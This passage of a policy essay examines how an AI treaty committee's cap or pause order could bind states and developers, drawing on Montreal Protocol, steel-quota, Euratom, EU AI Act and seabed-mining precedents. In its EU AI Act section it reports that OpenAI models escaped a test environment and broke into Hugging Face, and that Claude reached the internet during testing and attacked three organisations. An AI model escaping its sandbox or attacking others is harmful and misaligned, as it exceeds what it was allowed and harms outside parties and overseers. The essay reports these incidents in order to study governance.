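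That answer is weaker for AI than for war crimes. If a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic whoever built it, as Scher and colleagues think, a rule that most states obey might achieve very little. Guzman's reasoning is stronger if the danger grows more gradually with the number of powerful models, because a cap that one state violates would still reduce the danger.

Guzman also points out that if fishing nations let an international organisation set their quotas, each would do best by staying outside while the others limited their catch. The difficulty would then be persuading states to join the organisation, not getting them to agree on a rule. He finds such transfers of power rare and modest in practice, and notes that even the World Trade Organization, whose rules allow votes, operates by consensus. His own proposal is much weaker than majority rule. He wants international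 bodies to issue more standards that are not formally binding, and states to face stronger expectations of following them.

Others doubt that formal consent is the right thing to look at. In *COPing with Consent* (2002), the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée studied the many decisions that conferences of the parties adopt without a clear legal basis for binding states, but that governments treat as working rules. She thinks the authority of these decisions depends a good deal on how states make them together and on whether the states share an understanding of the rules' purpose. This kind of authority could help get states to follow technical guidance on how to count FLOP, but it seems less likely to restrain a government that has just voted no and whose leading company wants to train a model.

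In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined antitrust, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether governments were giving up consent. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states increasingly worked around it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, which were often markedly hierarchical. A rule that no state can be outvoted therefore protects small states less than it appears to. If an AI committee could never act over a member's objection, the strongest governments might settle the cap among themselves and impose it through their control of chips.

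The case for binding a dissenting state is strongest when the voting clause is narrow. A state that ratifies a clause like the Montreal Protocol's knows which number may change, by what majority and with how much notice, and its legislature can debate these terms before ratification. Guzman considers it a fiction that states once agreed to the general process by which custom becomes law, but that criticism doesn't apply to a voting clause that a parliament has read and approved. It would apply more strongly to a clause that let the committee decide which AI activities it could regulate.

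### The limit set by national law

A committee's decision can bind a state under international law without having any effect in that state's own courts. American judges have addressed this question in two cases relevant to an AI treaty, the first of which concerned the Montreal Protocol.

In 1997 the parties used an adjustment to phase out methyl bromide, a pesticide, in industrialised countries by 2005. The protocol allowed exemptions for uses that the parties agreed were critical. For 2005 the parties granted the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. In their decisions, the parties also told governments to take available stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production and imports, although the country's stockpile appeared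 to be at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the group's claim and held that the decisions on exemptions were not "law" that American courts could enforce. The judges called the clause behind them an "agreement to agree". They compared it to a treaty on saving fuel whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, which no one would consider American law. Other governments could press the United States in negotiations, but the group couldn't do so in court. The judges also warned that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or let governments amend a treaty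 without the Senate.

The exemption decisions were not adjustments, as both sides in the case agreed. Adjustments have a stronger claim to bind under American law, because Congress had defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". The same meeting of states can thus make one decision that automatically becomes part of American law and another that does not, depending on which treaty clause the meeting uses and what Congress wrote beforehand. The court didn't say whether its constitutional doubts extended to future adjustments.

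One of the judges, Harry Edwards, stressed in a separate opinion that the Supreme Court hadn't yet decided whether a ruling by an international court takes effect in American law. The Supreme Court settled the question two years later, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction was binding law for Texas. The justices accepted that the United States had a duty under international law, but they read the UN Charter's promise to comply with such rulings as a commitment that the government would act later, and Congress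 could pass a law to carry it out. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

If the United States were the dissenting party in the cap example, its duty to the other parties could begin on the day the new cap took effect, while its company remained free to train. Much would depend on the law Congress passed when the country joined. If that law defined the treaty to include later changes to the cap, an American regulator could apply the 10²³ cap at once, and the company would probably challenge it on the constitutional ground that the D.C. Circuit left open. Congress could avoid that challenge by doing what it did with methyl bromide, when it told the EPA to follow the protocol's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to go no further. An AI law written that way would keep American developers at 10²⁴ until Congress voted again.

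## How can a committee's ruling bind a company?

Because a state's duty doesn't automatically reach its companies, as the American cases show, an AI treaty needs some way of getting a ruling from the committee to the developer. It can address the company itself, through a ruling with direct effect. It can oblige each government to pass a law that its companies must obey. Or it can make something that companies want, such as customers or chips, depend on compliance. Governments have used all of these methods on private firms, with mixed results. (The International Seabed Authority also signs contracts with the mining firms it licenses.)

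### Orders to coal and steel producers

The first international body with wide powers over private firms was probably the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded in 1951. The *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* gave it nine members, who decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. Its decisions were "binding in all their details", and a decision addressed to one firm bound that firm as soon as it was notified, without any parliament having to act first.

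The treaty also allowed fines to be collected through the ordinary debt-recovery procedures of the firm's own country, once a minister there had certified that the decision was authentic. A national court couldn't reopen the case, because only the Community's own court could suspend enforcement. Officials who checked a firm's figures had the same rights on its premises as national tax inspectors.

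But the High Authority needed the Council's agreement to use its most intrusive power. If demand collapsed and it saw a "manifest crisis", it could set a production quota for each firm and fine violators up to the full value of the excess output. Each of the six governments had one vote in the Council, and approval normally required a majority of four that included a state producing at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the votes split evenly, the plan could still pass after a second reading, provided two such states supported it.

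The High Authority asked for quotas in 1959, when cheap American coal and imported oil had left European mines with growing stocks they couldn't sell. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported for *Le Monde* that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour and the three larger countries voted against. Because France and Germany, the two major coal producers, both objected, the tie could not be broken in the High Authority's favour. If only one of them had objected, the plan could have passed.

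CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), an account from a digital archive on European integration, instead describes all six governments as opposed to direct intervention. Laybourn's report is probably the better guide to the vote, since he wrote it the next day and recorded how each country voted. The accounts differ less on the reasons. Germany feared a move towards a planned economy, and France did not want identical measures for countries at different points in the business cycle. The French minister Jeanneney, who chaired the meeting, said that a supranational authority had no business restricting the output of individual firms.

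Jeanneney objected to a power provided for in a treaty his country had ratified. Governments had accepted the power in principle eight years earlier but refused it the first time they had to apply it to their own mines. The High Authority resorted to recommendations and aid for Belgian mines, and according to CVCE the episode damaged its influence.

The quotas finally came into use for steel in 1980, by which time the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's work and the Community had nine members. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 January 1981 vol 996 cc1235-52* (1981), the British industry minister Norman Tebbit said that producers had been limiting their deliveries voluntarily since the end of 1977. He said that when demand fell sharply in the third quarter of 1980, the Commission proposed tighter voluntary limits, but some firms, mainly German and Italian, were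 reluctant, and the producers no longer trusted one another.

The Commission proposed compulsory quotas early in October. Every government except West Germany's agreed, and West Germany gave way on 30 October after three Council meetings and some compromises. The quotas applied to each firm that made more than 6,000 tonnes a quarter. The Commission set them to hold total output about 14 per cent below its level a year earlier, and it recruited inspectors to check the firms' returns. The treaty didn't require unanimity, but the governments spent most of the month reaching it. They had time to do this because the first quotas covered a quarter that had already begun.

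The Commission fined firms that broke the quotas. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1983 vol 37 cc293-4W* (1983), a written answer to the British parliament, lists 18 companies fined for overproduction between the end of 1980 and the end of 1981. Eleven were Italian and four were German, so most came from the two countries whose firms had resisted the voluntary limits. The fines total about 45.6 million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro. One German company, Klöckner, owed nearly three quarters of that, 33.4 million.

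The standard fine was generally 75 ECU per tonne, according to an opinion in a later case before the Court of Justice. At that rate, Klöckner's fine would cover about 445,000 tonnes of steel. Steel sold for much more than 75 ECU a tonne, so a producer with idle furnaces could find it worthwhile to exceed its quota and pay the fine. The treaty would have allowed a fine equal to the steel's full value. An equivalent fine under an AI treaty would equal the value of the model that the company trained in breach of the order, which could be enormous and would be very hard to estimate.

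### Euratom and the fuel plant at Lingen

Another European treaty lets the Commission take over part of a company. The 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lists four sanctions for firms that break the rules. In order of severity, they are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of the firm's nuclear material.

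The Commission used the third of these in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American-owned company with a fuel plant at Lingen in West Germany. *Commission Decision 90/413/Euratom* (1990) describes how, on 8 May, workers left a pallet holding three boxes of enriched uranium, about 147 kilograms in all, next to empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later another employee assumed all the containers were empty and replaced their radiation labels. An ordinary goods lorry took them to Luxembourg airport, and they flew to Seattle as cargo. The parent company's staff found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and the Lingen plant reported it to the Commission the next day.

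The Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything, but it considered the negligence too serious for a warning. It put the company under administration for four months, but only for matters connected with safeguards. On those matters, the administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers and staff.

This is the closest precedent for stopping a training run from inside a company. An administrator in the building could tell the engineers to stop and could see whether they had. The AI counterpart to removing a company's nuclear material would be removing its chips.

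The administrators did not start until 21 August, fourteen weeks after the company had reported its own error. The Commission heard the company on 13 July and imposed the sanction on 1 August. The treaty required the Commission and the German government to choose the administrators together, and Germany agreed in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision 90/465/Euratom* (1990). Germany cooperated throughout, but a government that wanted to protect its company could have rejected every name.

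The company then appealed to the court on 6 October, which automatically suspended the sanction under Euratom's rules. The Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ran out (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1990). The two-month suspension did little harm because the company did not object to the administrators staying. An AI developer racing a competitor would probably have used that time to finish its model.

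The Commission used Article 83 again in 1997, in a case about the Spanish fuel plant at Juzbado. According to *Commission Decision 97/873/Euratom* (1997), this plant too had sent undeclared nuclear material to the United States. These cases show that an international body can discipline a private firm in a sensitive industry. But both cases involved mistakes, and neither plant was doing work its government considered vital to national power.

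### The EU AI Act

The European Union has direct powers over AI developers. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that binds companies in every member state without national legislation. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for these models.

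The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model. Under the Act, these are requests, but a company that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities collect such a fine much as they collected the fines on steel producers.

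The member states vote on the general rules. The Commission must submit certain drafts, including its approval of an industry code of practice and its detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, to a committee of national representatives. The committee supports a draft if at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. If a majority of that size votes against it, the Commission can't adopt it, but can revise it or take it to an appeal committee. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can usually adopt the draft.

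The Act handles the computing threshold differently. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, which brings extra duties. The Commission can change that figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states in the Council object within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

Under the AI Act, the Commission alone decides whether to investigate a developer, evaluate its model, require changes or impose a fine. A separate board with one representative from each member state can give advice, but governments don't vote on individual companies. In 1959 three governments could protect their coal mines from a quota, and in 1990 Germany had to agree on who would supervise the plant at Lingen. Today France has no comparable vote over a case against a French developer, although it can lobby the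 Commission.

The first test of these powers began within weeks, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

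Bloomberg reported on 4 December, and Reuters relayed the same day, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

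It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission might treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already contested the law's reach in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute matters for the running case because the danger there also appears before release. If the lawyers are right, the EU can keep the finished model off its market but may have no power over the training run that produced it.

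### A duty to pass national laws

Drafters of AI treaties that leave companies to national law usually follow the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Article VII requires each state party to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to make violations a crime. Each party must also set up a national authority to deal with the international organisation in The Hague and with the other parties.

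This method leaves enforcement to national courts and police, which makes it easier for governments to accept, but it depends on every legislature passing the necessary laws. The convention took effect in April 1997. In 2003 the parties had to adopt an action plan because many still lacked adequate laws. Two decades after the convention took effect, the organisation counted only around three in five parties as having laws that covered all the basic measures.

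The United States ratified the convention days before it took effect, but Congress didn't pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. International inspectors didn't reach American commercial plants until 2000. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A company affected by an AI treaty could hope for similar delays and exceptions.

Judges can also narrow such a law. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of her husband's lover. Prosecutors charged her under the chemical weapons law, whose wording seemed broad enough to cover her. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction, and most of the justices held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach a local crime of that sort. The result was sensible, but a developer's lawyers might similarly argue that a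 vaguely worded AI law doesn't apply to their client's experiment.

The AI drafts use the same method. Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It treaty forbids each party to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train a model above the limits. A party that discovers an illegal run must report it to the agency and halt it. Scher and colleagues also rely on national legal prohibitions, backed by chip monitoring, to stop dangerous research.

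Article IV sets no deadline for passing the laws, and its clause on pauses doesn't specify who receives the agency's order. Since the duties fall on governments, the order would presumably go to the government, which would need a legal basis for passing it on to the company. A law that only banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would not provide one, because the agency can also pause a smaller run that was legal until then. The national law would have to make it an offence to continue a run of any size after an order to pause it.

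### Approval for carbon projects

An international body can also influence companies by controlling something they want. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, allowed companies to earn credits by cutting emissions in developing countries. They could sell the credits to buyers in industrialised countries, who used them to meet emission targets. A wind farm or a chemical plant earned nothing from the scheme until the mechanism's Executive Board had registered the project and later issued the credits.

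The board has ten members. Each of the five UN regional groups has one seat, small island states have one, and industrialised and developing countries have two more each. Members try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision needs three quarters of the members present and voting. When all ten vote, that means eight votes, so any three members can block a decision. Under the original rules, a project was registered automatically after eight weeks unless a government involved in it or at least three board members asked for a review.

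This gave the board power over private businesses, although it had no right to give them orders. It registered more than 7,000 projects and refused others. In 2008 it suspended one of the largest companies that audited projects, after finding faults in its procedures. The board didn't need police to enforce the suspension, because the auditor's reports had no value while the board wouldn't accept them.

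The same power made the board's decisions worth influencing. In *UN Approval of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction Projects in Developing Countries*, Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) analysed its decisions on about 250 methods for calculating emission cuts and about 1,000 projects. They found that the decisions depended on formal quality criteria but also on political and economic factors, including whether a country with an interest in the case had a member on the board. This doesn't prove that members traded favours, since a member may understand projects at home better than colleagues do. But a committee that approved individual AI models would face the same suspicion, with much more money at stake.

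The board's influence also depended on the price of its credits, which sold for more than €20 in 2008. By the end of 2012 the price had fallen below €1, as supply grew and the EU, the main buyer, prepared to accept far fewer of them. Companies then had little reason to seek the board's approval. An AI committee that controlled access to a market would have a similar weakness. It could deter a developer that needed foreign customers, but not one that planned to use its model internally or sell it to its own government.

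### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using market access to put pressure on countries. An International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards and certify countries after checking that they had adopted the standards in law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

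Under one version of the standards, each country would have to license any frontier model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe its data, methods and hardware to the national regulator beforehand, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The international organisation would never give the developer orders, so a country would have less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would take its industrial secrets. Trager and colleagues note that the arrangement wouldn't need a treaty granting the organisation special authority. Each country would set the consequences of a missing certificate through its own trade law.

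They borrow the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and can restrict the airlines of those that don't. Mexico failed such a check in May 2021. Its airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law and strengthened its regulator. The restrictions worked, but they took more than two years and applied to every Mexican airline, including any that flew safely.

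Governments often lose interest in punishing one another, so the proposal includes an optional safeguard: a country could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the import and export bans. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to agree among themselves to avoid it. But the bans would hold only while the largest markets took part, and Trager and colleagues accept that if a few of those markets left, they could start a chain of withdrawals. They also concede that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods, and they exclude military AI from the proposal.

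Nobody has set up such an organisation, and national laws have since developed in ways that would complicate its work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, South Korea and Singapore. Nearly all covered the same four functions in similar terms, but they differed in almost everything else. Only the EU and South Korea combined a definition of regulated models with a numerical threshold. A licensing rule based on FLOP would therefore require new law in most of the others.

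The certifiers could instead judge results, as the body that monitors money laundering does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes. That would give countries more freedom but leave more room for argument about whether a powerful country had passed.

### What would happen to a pause order?

Suppose the company in the running case needs six more weeks to finish training its model, and the committee votes today for a pause. The table compares what might happen next, with times estimated from the precedents.

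| Route | Who receives the order | Who enforces it | How long it might take | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, as for steel | The company | The secretariat sets fines; national authorities collect them | Binding on receipt; fines come months later | The company may prefer to pay |
| Administrator, as at Lingen | The company | An official inside the company, chosen with the host government | Fourteen weeks at Lingen | The government may reject every candidate; an appeal may suspend the measure |
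| EU AI Act | The company | The European Commission | More than four months without a formal investigation in 2026 | The research exemption may cover training; the company may stay out of the EU market |
| National law | The host government | A national regulator and courts | Days if the law is ready; about eighteen months for the US chemical weapons law | The law may be missing or too narrow; the government may not use it |
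| Withheld approval, as for carbon credits | The company | The committee, by refusing approval | Immediate for a model awaiting approval | The company can finish training and use the model internally |
| Certification of countries | Nobody; the host country risks its certificate | Other countries' trade authorities | More than two years for Mexico's airlines | A country with a large home market may accept the loss |

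On these estimates, only an order with direct effect that the company chose to obey or a national law already in force could stop the run within six weeks. The slower methods may still be useful before training starts, because a developer that expects to lose its European customers or its supply of chips has a reason not to begin a dangerous run.

The precedents probably make some routes look slower than they need to be. At Lingen, the Commission was acting after uranium had been shipped by accident, and no one expected another such shipment soon. A treaty could appoint administrators in advance and station them at every large developer. It could also provide that an appeal doesn't suspend an emergency order, which was the normal rule for coal and steel.

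A treaty could combine direct effect with national law by requiring every party, before joining, to make it a crime for a company to continue training after receiving the committee's order. The company would have to stop at once, and national police could act if it didn't. In the United States, such a law would face the D.C. Circuit's constitutional doubts about international lawmaking. Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring an American regulator to issue its own order within a day of the committee's, but the regulator's superiors could then tell it to wait.

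The committee would also have to know whether the company had stopped. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, countries would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. An inspector could notice within hours that the chips were still training a model. If the company refused to shut them down, the host government would have to cut the power, because it has authority over the building in every treaty described here.

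## What has happened at the International Seabed Authority, which licenses companies?

The deep seabed lies outside every country's territory, and the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining there on behalf of more than 170 member states. Its council of 36 states grants contracts to private companies, so it is probably the closest precedent for a treaty committee that licenses AI developers. The Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors by July 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has never authorised commercial mining, and one company that waited years for its permission has now asked the United States instead.

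### Rules for an industry that did not exist

In the 1970s, mining companies expected to be lifting nodules from the Pacific floor within a decade or two. Nodules are lumps of rock, often potato-sized, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take them all. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea therefore declared the international seabed the common heritage of mankind and created the Authority to manage it. The convention also limited production, required miners to share technology with the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, and made governments help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

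The United States voted against the convention, and President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. His government disliked these terms and had no guaranteed seat on the Council. It also objected to a clause under which a later conference could change the mining rules even for parties that had voted against the change. Most other industrial countries did not join either. By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the Authority was about to open without the states that had the mining companies and most of the money.

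Governments rewrote the seabed mining rules before the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took effect. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) removed the production limits, the compulsory sharing of technology and the duty to pay for a mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. It also changed how the Council votes. The agreement overrides the convention wherever the two conflict, and any country that has joined the convention since then has accepted both. Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had all joined by 1997.

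The United States signed the 1994 agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998, but the Senate has never voted on full membership. The agreement offers a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention took effect, which was the United States. The offer still stands, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records that Italy won a seat that month on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined.

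Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, tentatively suggests that the United States did not join the Authority because developing countries would not accept weighted voting. This seems doubtful, since the US government had signed the agreement containing the new voting rules.

### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

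The Assembly, which includes all members, elects the Council from five groups. Four reflect an interest in minerals or a special need, and the fifth balances the regions. For voting, the groups form four chambers, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision that the rest of the Council supports.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | Its own |
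| B | 4 | States among the eight largest investors in seabed mining | Its own |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from land, at least two of them developing states | Its own |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries | Shared with the developing states in group E |
| E | 18 | States chosen for regional balance | Developing states share a chamber with group D; the others have none |

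The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and no chamber may oppose it by a majority. When all 36 members vote, at least 24 must be in favour, but three members of the same group (A, B or C) can still block the decision. In 2027 France, Germany and South Korea will hold three of the four investor seats in group B, so together they could block any such decision.

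The investor seats were meant to protect countries that had invested in mining, yet France has called for a ban on deep-sea mining and Germany for a pause. If an AI treaty reserved seats for the countries with the largest developers, those countries could also turn out to favor stricter or looser rules than expected, because a government can change its policy and still qualify for the same seat.

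The convention requires consensus for a few decisions, including the adoption of rules for mining, and the 1994 agreement kept that requirement. A single member of the Council can therefore hold up the mining code, the regulations that companies need before they can mine.

### Why a recommended plan is so hard to reject

A company that wants a contract submits a plan of work with an assessment of its environmental effects. The plan goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts elected by the Council, which decides by simple majority. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it.

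A plan that the commission has recommended can pass even if 34 of the Council's 36 members vote to reject it. This happens if the other two both belong to the investor group, because that chamber is then split two against two and has no majority for rejection. The plan also passes if the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days. If the commission hasn't recommended a plan, the Council can approve it only under its ordinary voting rule.

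The rule protects investors, because exploring the seabed costs a great deal before a mine earns anything, and companies feared that a hostile majority would refuse them permission after they had spent the money. The 1982 text protected them even more. It let the Council reject a recommended plan only by consensus, not counting the state behind the application. The 1994 agreement made rejection easier, though it is still very hard.

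The rule shifts much of the power over individual companies from governments to the commission. An AI treaty that copied it would let a panel of experts license a training run that almost every government on the committee opposed. A treaty could also reverse the rule, so that an expert recommendation to halt a run took effect unless a large majority of governments rejected it. The Seabed Authority's version favours the company because its drafters worried more about unfair refusals than about dangerous approvals.

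### The state behind each company

A private company can apply only if the member state whose nationality it has sponsors it. If another state or that state's nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. More than forty years after the convention, members are still negotiating what "effective control" means. Some look at who regulates the company and others at who owns it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that delegates made progress in July 2026 by treating control as a question of fact.

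The question matters because of companies like Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). It belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, but its sponsor is Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people. The Authority's records now use the country's own name, Naoero. Nauru worried that it couldn't pay for a serious accident and asked for clarification. Its request led the Council to ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, what a sponsor is responsible for.

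The judges replied in an advisory opinion in February 2011. A sponsoring state must pass and enforce laws requiring its company to obey the Authority's rules, and a contract with the company isn't enough. The state also has duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach and making sure the company assesses environmental effects. It is liable only if it failed in its duties and the failure caused damage. If a state did everything required and its company still caused harm that it couldn't pay for, nobody would have to cover the rest. The judges suggested that the Authority might set up a fund for such cases.

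They also held that rich and poor sponsors have essentially the same duties. If standards were lower for poor countries, companies could choose the sponsor with the weakest rules, as shipowners do when they register vessels under flags of convenience. NORI signed its exploration contract five months after the opinion.

### Nauru's deadline

Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can demand that the Council finish and adopt its rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan based on the general principles in the treaties.

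Nauru made this demand in mid-2021, on behalf of NORI. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a mining code. Governments disagreed about whether the Council would then have to approve an application or could still consider and refuse it. The Council declared that nobody should mine without rules, and set a new target of 2025 for the code. NORI didn't apply in the meantime, so the clause hasn't been tested. The company may have doubted that banks would lend against a provisional approval that half the members disputed.

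The Council missed the second target as well. In July 2025 it finished a line-by-line reading of the 107 draft regulations (Bottollier-Depois, 2025, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*). But the text was still full of brackets marking disputed wording, according to IISD's *ISA Council to engage in intersessional work on deep sea mining code*. A year later, members had not settled how to share the profits or whether the code should cover only nodules, and 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Work on the code began in 2014, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

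The two-year deadline put pressure on the Council but did not make agreement easier. The rules need consensus, so members that opposed mining could let the deadline pass. Their only risk was that someone would use the disputed clause on provisional approval, which nobody then tried to do.

### The American licence

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. A US law of 1980, little used for decades, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration license American companies to explore and mine there. On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up such licences, and TMC USA applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States isn't a party to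 the convention and doesn't accept that it needs the Authority's permission.

The company kept its contracts with the Authority while it sought the American licence for many of the same areas. Greenpeace argues that the company needs both, because the contracts keep competitors away from the sites. The American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise.

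In July 2025 the Council asked its commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The Authority wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026. Each replied that it had no incidents to report, and two called the inquiry unlawful. NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) notes that these were the first contentious cases the chamber had heard. On 18 July 2026 the judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions so that the companies could answer them.

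That same month the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for another five years. Environmental groups were dismayed, and several governments put on record that the extension didn't prejudge the inquiry. The Council had little room to refuse. Under the 1994 agreement, it must extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but couldn't get ready to mine for reasons beyond its control. NORI had a strong argument that the delay was beyond its control, since the Council hadn't written the mining rules. Greenpeace questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith, because the data NORI collected under its contract had helped TMC USA apply in Washington.

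NOAA has moved much faster than the Authority, whose Council won't resume work on its code until March 2027. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early stage of NOAA's process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA has also certified TMC USA's exploration application. On 30 September, conservation groups sued over that certification, complaining that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA's decision on both its exploration licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

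The Authority can't cancel an American permit, and in July its members couldn't even agree to ask the judges for advice about unilateral mining. Members do have some indirect means of pressure. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so buyers in member states could face legal trouble. *Combating unregulated mining* (Wang, 2026) proposes borrowing from the rules against illegal fishing, under which countries close their ports and markets to offending boats. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law obliges even a non-party to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining, partly because clouds of sediment drift beyond any licensed area.

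### What carries over to AI developers

Companies came to the Authority voluntarily because its contracts give them exclusive rights to sites, which other members' companies have to respect. An AI developer already owns or rents its data centre, so a licence from an AI committee would give it nothing new unless the committee also controlled access to chips or customers. Developers would therefore probably have to be compelled to seek a licence.

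A data centre stands inside a country whose government can shut it down, which would help an AI committee enforce its decisions. The Authority has no such help in the middle of the Pacific. But states would surely ask for more in return for letting a committee license their data centres, because they would be giving up control over part of their own territory and economy. The states that joined the Authority gave up only a claim to seabed that none of them owned.

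Sponsorship would work fairly well for AI, with one change. The natural sponsor for a training run is the state where the chips are, since it can stop the run, but the developer's home state should also be responsible. If an American company trained a model in the Gulf, a rule based only on nationality or only on location would leave one of the two governments with no duty. The 2011 opinion's standard is less suitable because a government that made reasonable efforts is not liable under it. That is fair for an oil leak or a damaged patch of seabed, but a model could do catastrophic and irreversible harm, and the states that suffered it would have no one to seek redress from if the government had made reasonable efforts.

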